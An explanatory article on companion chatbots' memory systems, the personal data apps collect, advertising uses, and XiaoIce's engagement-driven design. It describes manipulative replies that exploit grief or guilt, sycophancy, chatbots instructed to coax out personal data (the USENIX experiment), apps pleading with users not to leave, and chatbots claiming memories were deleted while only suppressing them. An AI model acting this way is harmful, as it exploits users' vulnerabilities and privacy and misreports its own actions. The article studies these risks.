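# Personal data in companion chatbots and the risk of manipulation

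## How a companion chatbot comes to know its user, and what counts as manipulation

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI that people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies build chatbots for this purpose. Replika gives each user one companion with a name and an avatar. On Character.AI, people talk to characters that they or other users have written. XiaoIce, which Microsoft launched in China in 2014, is older than both. People also use chatbots as companions when no one has marketed them that way. *She’s Like a Person but Better* (2025) traces companionship to qualities that chatbots share regardless of how they are advertised, such as constant availability and inexhaustible tolerance.

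Companion chatbot users are hard to count. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey that Elon University ran in May 2026, classed 27% of American adults who use the internet as companion users. Its definition was broad enough to include anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement in the past six months, as 66% of the group had. Only 9% had used one for romantic chat, and 8% had used Character.AI.

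People tell companion chatbots intimate things, and the chatbots use some of this information in later replies. Adapting replies to known or inferred information about an individual user is called personalisation. Companies market it as a convenience, but critics suspect that it also makes chatbots more flattering, harder to give up and better at changing what people think or do.

### How a program without memory remembers

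A language model, the program that writes the replies, keeps nothing between conversations. It is a very large set of numbers fixed by training, and answering a message does not change them. When a user sends a message, the model takes in a text, called the prompt, and computes a continuation. Even within a single conversation, the surrounding app produces the apparent memory. Sampson and Bogen (2025) explain in *It's (Getting) Personal* that the app can attach the earlier messages to each new one behind the scenes and send them all to the model. Together, the messages must fit into the context window, the amount of text that the model can process at once. When the user starts a new conversation, the model receives nothing from earlier ones unless the developer has arranged for the app to include it.

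The simplest way to give the model information about the user is to put the full text of earlier conversations in its context window. The model then has everything the user wrote, in the user's own words. But many months of conversation can exceed the window, and a longer prompt costs more to process. Berrick and Gray (2025), in *Concepts in AI Governance*, say this cost could limit personalisation. Products therefore tend to be selective. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for context from past chats when that is likely to improve a response, and does not search the history every time.

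A memory profile is much shorter. It is a summary or list of facts about the user, which software produces and uses in four steps:

1. **Extraction.** A language model reads a conversation and writes down what seems worth keeping, such as a name, a preference or a worry.
2. **Storage.** The app saves these notes under the user's account, separately from the conversation itself.
3. **Retrieval.** When a new message arrives, the app picks out the notes that bear on it. A common method turns each note, and the new message, into a vector: a long list of numbers, computed so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. For a message *q* and a note *m* the app calculates the cosine similarity, *q·m* / (|*q*||*m*|), which approaches 1 as the two vectors point the same way, and takes the highest scorers. A question about rent can pull up a note about a mortgage although the two have no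 word in common.
4. **Insertion.** The app pastes the chosen notes into the prompt, usually out of the user's sight, and the model continues the text as though the user had just typed them.

If a profile is short enough, an app can skip retrieval and insert all of it every time.

Users once had to point out much of what they wanted a chatbot to remember. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a product announcement from June 2026, describes how this changed in ChatGPT. The first version of its memory, in April 2024, relied on strong cues such as an explicit request to remember a trip. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that goes through many conversations and writes notes without being asked. The 2026 version also revises the notes. For example, it puts a note about a July trip to Singapore into the past tense once July is over.

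How long a profile lasts is also a design choice. *Towards Ethical Personal AI Applications* (Lee, 2024) describes MemoryBank, a research system whose methods draw on Hermann Ebbinghaus's curve of human forgetting. Replika, by contrast, retains everything it has learned since the beginning, according to its help page *Is the chat history infinite*. Users can see only their last four months of chats, so they cannot check older parts of the profile against the conversations they came from.

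A survey profile uses information from outside the conversation. The user fills in a questionnaire, or a company already holds data on them, and the app puts a description of them into the prompt before the first message. Account settings are a common example. Sampson and Bogen list date of birth, sex, location and chosen interests among the details that services ask for. Survey profiles suit experiments because a participant can complete one in minutes. But a form that records age, political party and income lacks the personal detail that people share with a companion, so results about survey profiles don't necessarily apply to memory profiles, or vice versa.

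Any of these can hold inferred data, meaning facts that the system works out and the person never stated. Sampson and Bogen describe software that compresses a user's behaviour into a string of numbers, which makes it hard even to tell which traits the system has captured. Developers could also retrain a model on one person's conversations, though they mostly use retraining to adapt models to groups of users or fields of work.

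### One disclosure, followed through the system

Colin, an invented user, is 46 and has had a companion app for a few months. One evening the app messages him first, saying that he seemed quiet the day before and asking whether everything is all right. Colin replies that his divorce came through three weeks ago and that he doesn't know how he will pay the mortgage alone.

This is self-disclosure (telling another party personal information about oneself), and the app's design helped bring it about. Companion apps ordinarily send unprompted messages. Replika promises in its App Store listing that the companion checks in "when it matters, not just when you open the app". Berrick and Gray add that a chatbot may encourage people to disclose more if it signals steadfast acceptance, or expresses sadness when a user hasn't confided for a while. Many people need little encouragement to confide. In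 the Elon University survey, 39% of companion users had told an AI things they would not tell other people, while only 31% had a lot of trust or complete trust that their conversations were private.

That night the extraction step turns Colin's message into two notes, "recently divorced" and "worried about mortgage payments". It may add a third, "lonely in the evenings", which he never wrote. It may also add notes about his former wife. According to Replika's help page *Profile Information*, the chatbot usually remembers the friends and family a user mentions, and those people may never have opened the app.

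Six weeks later, Colin asks the companion what it thinks of a second-hand motorbike he has seen. Because the question involves money, the app retrieves its note about his mortgage and inserts it into the prompt. The companion replies, as a good friend might, "Lovely bike. You were worried about the mortgage in the spring, though. Is this the month for it?"

The company also keeps the notes in its records and can use them in ways Colin never sees. OpenAI may train its models on the chats and remembered information of personal accounts, unless the user turns that setting off. A company could also use the notes for advertising, since some lenders want to reach newly divorced men with money trouble. Bogen, who worked on AI policy at Meta, expects commercial pressure to push AI companies towards using such data to sell sponsored products, shift political views or hold people's attention. Even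 a company without advertisements gains, because customers have a reason to stay with the product that holds their history. *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, Bogen's essay, bases its argument on incentives and the record of social media, and does not document a companion app that targeted someone like Colin.

If Colin deleted the conversation on ChatGPT, a memory made from it might remain, so he would have to delete both. Telling the system not to mention the divorce again would reduce references to it but leave the original chat in place. Bogen's team tried deleting memories on several products and got inconsistent results. In some cases, a chatbot's reply stated that a memory was gone, but further questioning showed that the system was only suppressing it. One reader tried this with ChatGPT and could not reproduce it.

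### Persuasion, manipulation, sycophancy and dependence

Everyday speech runs these words together. They name different things, and a chatbot can do one without the others.

Persuasion is changing a person's attitude or behaviour through communication, by fair or unfair means. If the companion writes, "Missing a mortgage payment could cost you more than waiting for the bike, so ring the bank first", it is trying to persuade Colin, using a stored fact about him and giving him a reason he can check.

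Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement, for instance through guilt, deception or a known weakness. "You're leaving me alone tonight, after what she did to you?" presses on Colin's guilt and his divorce without giving him a reason to stay. A rough test for separating manipulation from legitimate influence is whether the sentence would still work if Colin could see the note behind it and its purpose. The advice about the bank would still work. The distinction is still blurred, because a true and relevant reminder can be timed for the hour when he is weakest.

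Sycophancy can take the form of agreement or perspective. Agreement sycophancy is excessive affirmation or flattery, such as "You did everything right in that marriage." Perspective sycophancy is excessive mirroring of the user's worldview in how a system frames information, and it is harder to spot because it need not contain a compliment. Suppose Colin has complained for weeks that courts favour wives, then asks neutrally how judges divide a house. An answer that begins "Since the system leans towards wives, you should expect to lose out" presents his own opinion to him as fact. Both forms can occur without anyone wanting anything from Colin, because a system may simply tend to produce pleasant replies.

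Emotional dependence is a condition of the user. A dependent user continues to need the chatbot and would be distressed to lose it, but doesn't get enjoyment or benefit to match. Colin describes both the need and the lack of enjoyment: "I don't even enjoy talking to it any more, but I can't sleep if I haven't." The lack of enjoyment or benefit matters because people can also miss a chatbot that does them good. That may be true of some of the 24% of companion users in the Elon University survey who said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot.

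Asking people whether they have been manipulated doesn't settle much either. In *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), 22% of American users of language models said they have felt manipulated, and 39% said they are growing overly dependent. The second figure refers to relying on a model for answers instead of thinking for oneself, not to emotional dependence. The first is hard to interpret because successful manipulation may go unnoticed, and a person can feel manipulated by an honest argument.

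### Three claims and a rival explanation

The suspicion about stored data breaks up into three causal claims, each of which could be true while the others are false.

Stored personal data can make a chatbot more sycophantic. A profile contains the user's opinions and self-image, so a model that tends to please has more to agree with. Researchers can test this by asking the same model the same question with and without the profile and comparing the answers. In several models, the profile increases sycophancy.

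The second claim is that memory deepens emotional dependence. Berrick and Gray suggest that a system which brings up old conversations can give users the false impression that it understands and cares for them. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, likewise argue that a relationship with a system that persists and remembers can matter emotionally in ways a one-off exchange cannot. These arguments may be plausible, but trials that tested the claim directly, by giving some people a chatbot with memory and others the same chatbot without it, have found small effects or none.

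The third claim, about persuasive power, is in dispute. Someone who knows about Colin's mortgage can choose the argument that will move him and the evening to make it. Choosing or writing a message to fit one person's traits is called microtargeting. A microtargeted message should be compared with an equally well-written one that uses no personal data, because a fluent model may persuade Colin without knowing who he is.

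That last possibility points to a rival explanation for all three. Berrick and Gray distinguish personalisation from personality (a system's human-like traits) and argue that personality alone can bring manipulation, over-reliance and emotional dependency. A chatbot can say "Please don't go yet" without any personal data about the user. On this view, the causes are relationship-seeking behaviour (a model's warmth, claimed feelings and signals of personal investment) and engagement optimisation (designing or training a system to increase time spent, messages sent or return visits). Sycophancy also has a source in training. Developers train models on human ratings, and Berrick and Gray note that this can teach a model to satisfy users when it should contradict them.

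Companion apps usually combine warmth with memory, so comparing their users with users of a plain assistant cannot separate the effects of the two. An experiment could do so by randomly assigning users to four versions of one app: warm or neutral, each with or without memory. If warmth alone explains how easily users are manipulated, adding memory should make no difference in either the warm or the neutral version. Berrick and Gray also think that personalisation can aggravate the risks of personality. If they are right, memory should make more difference in the warm version. If warmth alone is the explanation, a law requiring companies to delete what they have stored about Colin's divorce would protect his privacy but leave him about as easy to manipulate as before.

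Colin would also lose something if the chatbot forgot what he had told it. The usual argument for memory is continuity, which spares him from explaining the divorce again every evening and gives him advice that fits his circumstances. OpenAI gives the example of a diver who asks what to buy for an underwater camera. A model without memory returns a general checklist and leaves the diver to work out what is compatible, while a model with memory recommends a part that fits the diver's camera. OpenAI chose this example, and it concerns shopping rather than grief, but continuity can matter more in a crisis. Even when a user has turned memory off, OpenAI still makes limited use of context in rare, high-risk situations, presumably because a remark about suicide on Monday changes how the model should answer on Thursday.

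## What companion apps collect and what they use it for

For *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026) searched Apple's and Google's app stores in October 2025 for "AI companion", "AI girlfriend" and "AI boyfriend". They kept apps whose store pages advertised a lasting character, free-form conversation and AI-written replies. They excluded general assistants such as ChatGPT and characters built for a single task. After they merged duplicates, 489 apps remained.

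In December one of the researchers tested 30 companion apps on wiped phones. The sample included the ten most reviewed apps, ten picked at random from the rest of the top tenth, and ten from below the top tenth. In each app the researcher signed up under a placeholder name, created a companion where possible, sent nine scripted messages (one was "im depressed") and then tried to delete the chats, the companion and the account. The team also read the apps' privacy policies and terms of service. This method shows what users see and what companies put in writing, but not what happens on the companies' servers. Because popular apps are over-represented, the counts describe these 30 apps better than the whole market.

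### What the apps ask for and record

The researchers found privacy policies for 27 of the 30 apps. In 19, the company stated that it collects users' interactions with their companions, and in 19 that it collects pictures users upload or generate. The other companies may collect the same data under broader wording. CHAI, for example, refers to personal information that people provide when they "participate in activities" on its services, which could easily include a chat. EVA AI sends ordinary pictures shared with a "virtual friend" to an outside company that identifies the objects in them. It also collects "private" pictures but does not share them.

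Apps also record users' behaviour. Apple and Google make developers declare what they collect, and 18 of the apps declared "product interaction" on the App Store, a category that covers taps, scrolling and how often someone opens the app. Character.AI declared 18 types of data on the App Store, the most of any app, and said it uses six of them to track people across other companies' apps and websites. Some apps also collect search histories, and a search for a particular kind of companion can reveal as much about someone as a message to a companion.

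Companion apps collect some of the most sensitive information before the first message. Seven apps asked which gender the user wanted a companion to have. A man who picks a boyfriend tells the company something about his sexuality, even if the form doesn't ask about it. Seven apps asked directly about romantic or sexual interests, with options such as "forbidden love" and "secret affair" on BALA AI. European law treats sexuality, like health, religion and politics, as special category data, which gets stricter protection. Apple has a similar "sensitive info" label for its store pages. Brigham and colleagues found that only one of the apps that asked about orientation or interests declared that it collected sensitive info.

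A few companies offered users incentives to share more data. Linky AI gave in-app currency to users who uploaded photos or supplied their height, weight and occupation, and PolyBuzz sold its currency at a steep discount to people who linked a credit card. Yet the policies of 11 apps warned users against putting personal information in chats, at least if they didn't consent to its processing. Tolan, which describes its companions as friends, forbids users to submit anything that "contains personal data".

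According to their pages on Google's store, three apps do not encrypt data, and four do not let users request its deletion. For a fifth app, it was unclear whether users can request deletion. The researchers did not test whether these declarations were accurate.

### Gems, levels and other reasons to stay

Twelve of the 30 apps had levels of some kind. In some, an "intimacy" level rose as the user interacted with the companion, and a higher level could unlock features such as asking for photos. Six apps gave in-app currency for watching advertisements, and three gave it for spending time in the app. Anna AI Sweetheart gave one gem for every five minutes. Some apps sent notifications written as messages from the companion, and EVA AI presented its subscription offers the same way. Two apps pleaded with the user not to leave a chat.

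Brigham and colleagues call these mechanisms *potential* dark patterns, meaning designs that may steer people against their own interests. "Potential" is the right word because the team observed the designs but did not measure their effects on users. Most of these mechanisms need no personal data. Colin gets a gem every five minutes whether or not the app has stored anything about his divorce. This fits the rival explanation that engagement optimisation causes much of what critics attribute to memory. Still, the longer Colin talks, the more personal data he is likely to disclose.

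### What ChatGPT wrote down about 65 people

Colin can learn from a privacy policy that a company keeps notes, but not what is in them. Companies rarely let outsiders see memory profiles, so Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) used donated data for *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, a paper for the ACM Web Conference. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to a copy of the personal data that a company holds on them. Eighty regular ChatGPT users, recruited through the research platform Prolific, used this right to get their ChatGPT histories and donated them to the researchers. The team searched the files for confirmation messages from the tool that ChatGPT used to save memories, and traced each one to what the user had just written. They found 2,050 memories, belonging to 65 of the 80 people.

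Only 84 of the memories, or 4%, followed a message with an explicit request, so ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked. These figures come from a crude test that looked for expressions such as "remember", "note that" and "save", and would miss a request phrased some other way. But it would have to miss a great many requests to change the overall result.

The team had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classify the memories using the GDPR's definitions. It labelled 28% of them as personal data and 7%, or 151 memories, as special category data. Health was the most common subject among those 151, and 35 of the 65 people had at least one such sensitive memory. OpenAI's stated policy is that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asks. Users asked for only 84 memories of any kind, so if the labels are right, at least 67 of the 151 sensitive ones were saved without a request.

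The labels are unreliable, though. On a sample of 100 memories, two human annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with the model only 74% of the time on average. The 28% figure also looks low under the GDPR, which counts any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data. By that definition, nearly every memory in a named account would qualify.

Psychological content may matter more for manipulation. The model classified 52% of the memories as containing it, such as a note that a user feared failure when making big career decisions. Most of this content concerned desires, which include preferences and goals. Someone who wanted to influence Colin would probably learn more from a note on what he wants than from his address.

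The memories were mostly faithful to what people had written. In a workshop version of the paper, Dash and colleagues report that on average 84% of the words in a memory also appeared in the user's messages or in earlier memories. GPT-4o classified 77% of memories as stated or paraphrased from what users had said, another 14% as following logically from it, and the remaining 9% as having weak support or none. One user had asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana. That guess matters little, but a similar guess about someone's drinking could affect replies for months.

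This is only partial evidence about companion apps. People use ChatGPT for recipes and spreadsheets as well as personal troubles, and OpenAI tells it to avoid sensitive memories. A companion app has reason to save them, because remembering a user's divorce is part of what it sells. ChatGPT was also selective, saving about one memory for every eleven messages in the conversations that produced memories. When the researchers built imitations of the memory tool and also ran them on messages from which ChatGPT had saved nothing, the share of memories with personal data rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%. Replika, which keeps everything it learns, may be closer to these imitations than to ChatGPT.

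The audit's method finds memories that ChatGPT saved during a conversation, so it would probably miss notes from the background process that OpenAI added in 2025. Its sample was also skewed, since 58 of the 80 donors were men and nearly all lived in the United States or Europe. But the right of access also applies to companion companies with European users, so researchers could repeat the audit with data donated by Replika or Character.AI users.

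### Asking directly and asking kindly

Most of the information in these two studies came from people's ordinary use of a product. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (USENIX Security, 2025) tested how much more a chatbot could collect if it was designed to extract personal information. They randomly assigned 502 adults to 12 chatbots, with 40 to 45 users each. Each chatbot combined one of four sets of instructions with one of three freely available language models. Participants could talk about anything and knew only that the researchers were interested in their experience. Afterwards, the team explained the real purpose and let them withdraw. Software then counted the pieces of personal information in each conversation, using 103 categories, from names to bank details.

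| Chatbot | What its instructions asked for | Personal data obtained | Share of 40 confirmed fakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Ordinary conversation | Close to none | 3 |
| Direct | Open requests for personal data | Most, level with user-benefit | 16 |
| User-benefit | Help first, then requests | Most, level with direct | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Help, sympathy and shared stories along with requests | Less than direct, more than benign | 4 |

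Direct asking therefore obtained more personal data than the sociable approach, and the difference was statistically clear. Yet Zhan and colleagues describe the social strategies as the most effective in their abstract. That description is defensible, but it depends on how people reacted and how honest they were.

People who used the direct chatbot rated it as riskier for their privacy and trusted it less. Participants showed discomfort in about a third of its conversations, and one wrote of feeling "like I was being interrogated". No one reported discomfort with the reciprocal chatbot, and people trusted it about as much as the benign one although, unlike the benign one, it was collecting data.

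Participants also lied less to this chatbot. The researchers took a sample of people who admitted giving false details and confirmed 40 cases, mostly by comparing the conversations with the participants' Prolific records. Of the 40, 33 had talked to the direct or user-benefit chatbot (see table). One said in the chat that the name "Josh" was fictitious "for safety reasons". The researchers did not subtract invented answers from the totals, so the experiment does not establish which chatbot gathered the most *true* information.

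For companion apps, the result for the sociable chatbot is the more worrying of the two, even though its count was lower. Over several months, a user who feels interrogated will probably leave, while one who feels understood may come back every evening and say a little more. The experiment can't confirm this extrapolation because it consisted of a single session with an unfamiliar chatbot. It also gives no evidence that any companion company has instructed its chatbots to collect data this way. A sympathetic manner is ordinary in companion apps, and companies have reasons for it unrelated to data. The information users disclosed in the experiment was also mostly mild. Age, hobbies and country came up most often, and health and income came up less.

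A side test compared chatbots with a plain form that offered people a more personalised chat in return for their details. Only 24% of people who saw the form disclosed anything, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to one of the three data-seeking chatbots. The chatbots also got fuller answers that included stories.

### Training and product improvement

Companies can use a conversation long after the chatbot has replied. In nine of the 27 privacy policies that Brigham and colleagues read, the company stated explicitly that it trains AI models on users' content. Fourteen were vaguer. BALA AI's refers to "improving our services", which could mean anything from fixing crashes to retraining the model on people's chats. Replika's, whose maker Italy had already fined partly over its privacy policy, refers to the companion learning from a user's interactions. That might describe a memory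 profile for one person, training that affects everyone, or both.

A user who regrets telling a chatbot about his divorce can delete the app's note about it if the app shows it to him, but he has no comparable way to remove whatever a model has learned from his chats. Only Grok's policies offered users a way to refuse to have their data used for training and still use the service. Jupi AI promised not to train on users' data but warned that the outside firms supplying its models might. A buyer can also acquire chat records along with the company, an issue that the sale of Character.AI has raised.

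### Advertisements chosen from conversations

The documents are more specific about advertising, at least for the two largest companies involved. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's interactions with its AI features, typed or spoken, to choose the advertisements and posts they see on its platforms. Its example is a user who chats about hiking and later sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or advertisements for boots. The change applied in "most regions". Conversations on WhatsApp affect what a person sees on their other Meta accounts only if they have linked WhatsApp to those accounts in Meta's Accounts Center.

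Meta's announcement points users to its general ad and feed controls but offers no setting that stops AI chats from being used to choose ads and feed content. TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see* reported that there is no opt-out. Users may not be able to protect their privacy just by limiting what they tell the AI, either. *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) compared versions of Instagram's privacy policy and found that Meta also collects what other people tell its AI about a user.

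Meta says it does not show people advertisements based on conversations about their religious or philosophical beliefs, sexual orientation, political views, health, racial or ethnic origin, or trade union membership. The list closely follows the EU's special categories. But it omits much of what people confide, such as divorce, debt and loneliness, so under these terms Colin's worry about his mortgage could help to select an advertisement. The announcement also does not extend the exclusions to recommended posts and videos.

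OpenAI started selling advertisements later and has expanded quickly. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it began a trial in the United States on 9 February 2026 with adults on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. By 21 October, advertisements were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. Plus, Pro, business and education accounts have no advertisements, and free users can avoid them by accepting fewer messages and features.

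According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system chooses advertisements using the current conversation, the user's general location and language, and information from the advertiser, including "context hints" that describe the kinds of conversation in which a product might be relevant. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats, saved memories and the user's earlier reactions to advertisements. Users can switch off personalisation altogether or only the part that draws on past chats and memory.

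Practice varies by region. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised advertisements in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a version that bases advertisements on the current topic until the user opts in to more personalisation. The article does not name a region, but it appeared on the day OpenAI announced that advertisers across Europe could start buying advertisements directly.

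OpenAI's rule about sensitive subjects differs from Meta's. It governs where advertisements are placed, and bars them from appearing near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) adds that the company's checks help to keep advertisements out of emotionally vulnerable contexts. The help page does not make clear whether a memory of Colin's insomnia could influence an advertisement shown a week later beside a chat about mattresses.

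OpenAI gives advertisers totals, such as views and clicks, but no access to chats or memories. An advertiser sees a user's messages only if the user starts a conversation with it through an advertisement, and then only the messages sent to it in that conversation. In September 2026 OpenAI began testing a format for these conversations. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes Sponsored Agents, which are chatbots that a business pays for and a user can talk to after clicking an advertisement.

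None of this shows that stored knowledge makes the advertising more effective. OpenAI has publicised a partner's finding that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each customer it gained through ChatGPT than through search advertising. But someone asking about diets is a good prospect for WeightWatchers even if ChatGPT has stored nothing about them. To measure the effect of stored knowledge, OpenAI would have to compare advertisements chosen with it and without it.

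Less is documented about companion apps themselves. Developers of nine apps in the Brigham study declared on Apple's store that their apps share a device identifier for tracking, and eight apps asked permission to track the user's activity across other apps and websites. Advertisers commonly use such data to recognise a person from one app to the next. This doesn't mean that they receive the person's conversations, and the study did not find that they do.

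Critics fear that advertising revenue will shape chatbots' conversations as well as the advertisements people see. When Meta announced its policy, an expert predicted in Fortune that the next step would be bots designed to keep people talking (Roytburg, 2025). Companies have an incentive to do this, since longer conversations give them more to learn from and more chances to show advertisements. OpenAI says its advertisements run on separate systems from the chat model, do not influence the model's replies, and have not led the company to optimise for time spent. Meta's announcement contains no comparable commitment about time. Outsiders can check whether an advertisement is labelled, but they would need a company's internal records to find out what it trains and tests its chatbot to maximise.

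## XiaoIce: a user profile built to lengthen conversations

*The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018), written by four of the people who built XiaoIce, describes a system that keeps a profile of each user and is designed to maximise the length of conversations.

The system Zhou and colleagues describe predates ChatGPT and took most of its replies from a database of old conversations. Microsoft expanded it from China to four more countries, including Japan, where it was called Rinna. By July 2018 it had 660 million active users, though Zhou and colleagues use "active" to mean subscribed, so the number who talked to it regularly may have been much lower. Some users grew very fond of it. *Much more than a chatbot* (Spencer, 2018), an article for Microsoft, mentions love letters, gifts and a group of fans who invited XiaoIce to dinner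 and ordered an extra meal in case it came.

In July 2020 Microsoft announced that XiaoIce would become an independent company. According to the company statement in Synced's *Microsoft Will Divest XiaoIce as an Independent Business* (2020), two of the paper's authors would run it, Harry Shum as chairman and Li Di as chief executive. Caixin's *Microsoft Spins Off ‘Sassy’ Chinese Chatbot With Harry Shum at Helm* (2020) reported that the move would cut the staff by two thirds. Li was still chief executive when TMTPost interviewed him in January 2024, but he lost the post later that year. In an interview for a Chinese news site, 凤凰网科技's *独家对话“小冰之父”* (2026), Li says that Shum had stopped him from training large models in China, and that Li was removed while investigating corruption in the company. The interview gives only Li's side. His new company, Nextie, began testing a product built on groups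 of AI agents in September 2026. Two months earlier, TechNode's *ByteDance’s Doubao and Alibaba’s Qwen to shut down AI agent features* (2026) had reported on the start of China's rules for human-like AI services.

### Counting turns

The designers measured success by conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of turns in a session. A turn is one message from the user and the chatbot's reply.

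One conversation in the paper shows how a reply from XiaoIce can raise this number. A man is nervous because his company wants him to sing in a competition. At turn 10 he says he is going to bed. XiaoIce tells him to go ahead, and adds that it will be dreaming of its idol, a singer. He asks about the singer, and the conversation runs to turn 19. Suppose he had two other sessions that month, of 20 and 30 turns. The nine extra turns would raise his average from (10 + 20 + 30) / 3 = 20 to (19 + 20 + 30) / 3 = 23.

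As it happens, 23 is also the average that Zhou and colleagues report for XiaoIce from its fourth generation on.

| Generation | Launch | Turns per session | Active users | Some of the new features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2014 | 5 | 2.9 million | Replies from a database |
| 2 | July 2014 | 7 | 5 million | More platforms |
| 3 | August 2015 | 19 | 20 million | Images and voice |
| 4 | August 2016 | 23 | 150 million | Chat about music and films |
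| 5 | August 2017 | 23 | 500 million | Newly generated replies, voice calls |
| 6 | July 2018 | 23 | 660 million | Empathy models |

For comparison, the XiaoIce paper gives 1 to 3 turns for digital assistants, 14.6 for Amazon's best conversational systems and 9 for conversations between humans. The human figure comes from the team's own user study, which the paper doesn't describe. It is also an odd benchmark, since two friends may stop after nine turns because they have settled what they wanted to discuss.

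The designers knew that a chatbot can inflate the number of turns in a conversation by repeatedly answering "I don't understand, what do you mean?", but few people will come back to a chatbot that does this. So they averaged the number of turns over one to six months of conversations and also tracked the number of active users. They even added functions that shorten sessions, such as weather reports and control of the lights at home, because they expected a useful companion to earn trust and keep people longer in the end.

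A long window filters out crude tricks that annoy users into leaving, but not emotional dependence, which makes users stay. Colin, who no longer enjoys talking to his companion but can't sleep without it, would add as many turns as a contented user. The average can also rise when people quit. If one user has 30-turn sessions and another has 4-turn sessions, the average is 17, and it rises to 30 when the second user quits. The count of active users would show that loss, but not how the remaining user is doing.

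Even a user's attempts to escape a subject can add turns to a conversation. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) includes an account from one user of more recent companion apps, who described a chatbot that kept returning to a painful experience despite attempts to move on. Guo and colleagues do not treat engagement or attachment as a sufficient measure of a companion's value. Li now calls a related measure, the number of daily users, worthless because it ignores the cost of computing.

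### One message through the system

After XiaoIce mentioned its idol, the man wrote, "You like Ashin that much, huh?" Ashin sings in the band Mayday. The software first rewrites a message, if necessary, so that it makes sense on its own. This one needed no change, but in the next message the software replaced "him" with "Ashin".

Classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) then label the message by topic, intent, sentiment and opinion, and track how the user's mood has changed during the session. If the system recognises the account, it adds the user's stored profile. Zhou and colleagues call the resulting list the query empathy vector. A second list, the response empathy vector, specifies what the reply should be like. Hand-written rules set the reply's intent, sentiment and opinion based on the user's, and the rest comes from XiaoIce's fixed character.

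| | The man's message | The intended reply |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Music, Ashin | Music, Ashin |
| Intent | Request | Inform |
| Sentiment | Sad and nervous, then neutral | Happy |
| Opinion | Neutral | Positive |
| Age and gender | 25, male | 18, female |
| Interests | Singing, music | Music, games, films, singing |
| Occupation | Salesman | AI chatbot |
| Personality | Quiet, serious | Reliable, sympathetic, affectionate |

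The man never mentions his age or job in this conversation, so both must have come from the profile. Such a profile can include inferred data. In voice conversations, for example, XiaoIce's software estimated the user's age and gender from the sound of their voice.

The dialogue manager receives the rewritten message, the earlier conversation and both lists, and chooses what kind of response to give. A photograph leads to a comment on the picture. An extremely unhappy message can start a comforting routine, which had run in more than 50 million sessions. Ordinary text goes to the general conversation engine, where a topic manager decides whether to change the subject. It checks for signs that the conversation is stalling, such as a reply that only repeats the user's words, or bland messages like "OK" and "go on". It ranks possible new topics by their relevance, freshness and popularity, by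 how often other users have accepted them, and by how well they fit the interests in this user's profile.

In the singing conversation, XiaoIce changed the topic at turn 13 by bringing up an Ashin song, "The Time Machine". According to Zhou and colleagues, the system had detected that the man didn't know the singer and was about to leave. He had said "Ah! Boring" and that he was going to bed. They present this as an example of the topic manager working well.

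For the reply itself, the engine gathers up to 400 candidates from past exchanges, up to 400 sentences from news and public lectures, and up to 20 that a neural network writes on the spot. The network combines the two empathy vectors, **e**_Q for the message and **e**_R for the reply, into one:

**v** = σ(**W**_Qᵀ**e**_Q + **W**_Rᵀ**e**_R)

The matrices **W** hold weights learned in training, and σ converts each resulting number to a value between 0 and 1. The network uses **v** to choose every word, so two users can get different answers to the same question. Finally, a ranking program scores all the candidates, and the engine picks one at random from those above a threshold. The man got "Why not? You don't like him?", which invites him to reply.

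The ranking program had learned from examples that people graded from 0 to 2, and the grades already favoured long conversations. A reply got a 0 if it was likely to end the conversation, a 1 if it would probably help keep the conversation going, and a 2 if it was empathetic and likely to drive the conversation forward. For a user with a stomach ache, "Have you been drinking hot water?" got a 1, and "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" got a 2.

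For comments on pictures, the grades were based on how often users had replied to a comment, an early step towards training chatbots directly on users' reactions. But no algorithm tuned the whole system to maximise turns. Zhou and colleagues describe conversation mathematically as a series of decisions that earn rewards, but say that in practice they worked by trial and error, giving a new feature to some users, comparing the results and keeping what worked.

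### How much depended on the individual

Most of the data XiaoIce used to reply to a user came from other people. By May 2018 its designers had collected more than 30 billion exchanges between XiaoIce and its users, and the system drew 70% of its replies from its own past conversations. The designers removed exchanges that contained identifying details, but a reply that had comforted one user could still be sent to another. They also used conversation data to choose XiaoIce's character. They labelled the conversations of millions of people, set aside users who swore, bullied or made inappropriate requests, and found that most of the remaining users were young women. They therefore made the main Chinese version of XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl.

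XiaoIce used data about the individual user in fewer places. Its working memory held what the user had said and felt during a session but was cleared before the next. The user's profile carried over between sessions and influenced the choice of topic, the wording of newly generated replies and the ranking of candidate replies.

In the published tests, little of the length of conversations can be attributed to the profile. Comments on pictures, which largely reused what people had posted under similar images, doubled the number of turns in conversations that contained images. The topic manager added half a turn per session to general conversation over a month, but the profile was only one of five factors it used to rank topics. Adding newly written replies and sentences from news and lectures to the database of past exchanges also added half a turn.

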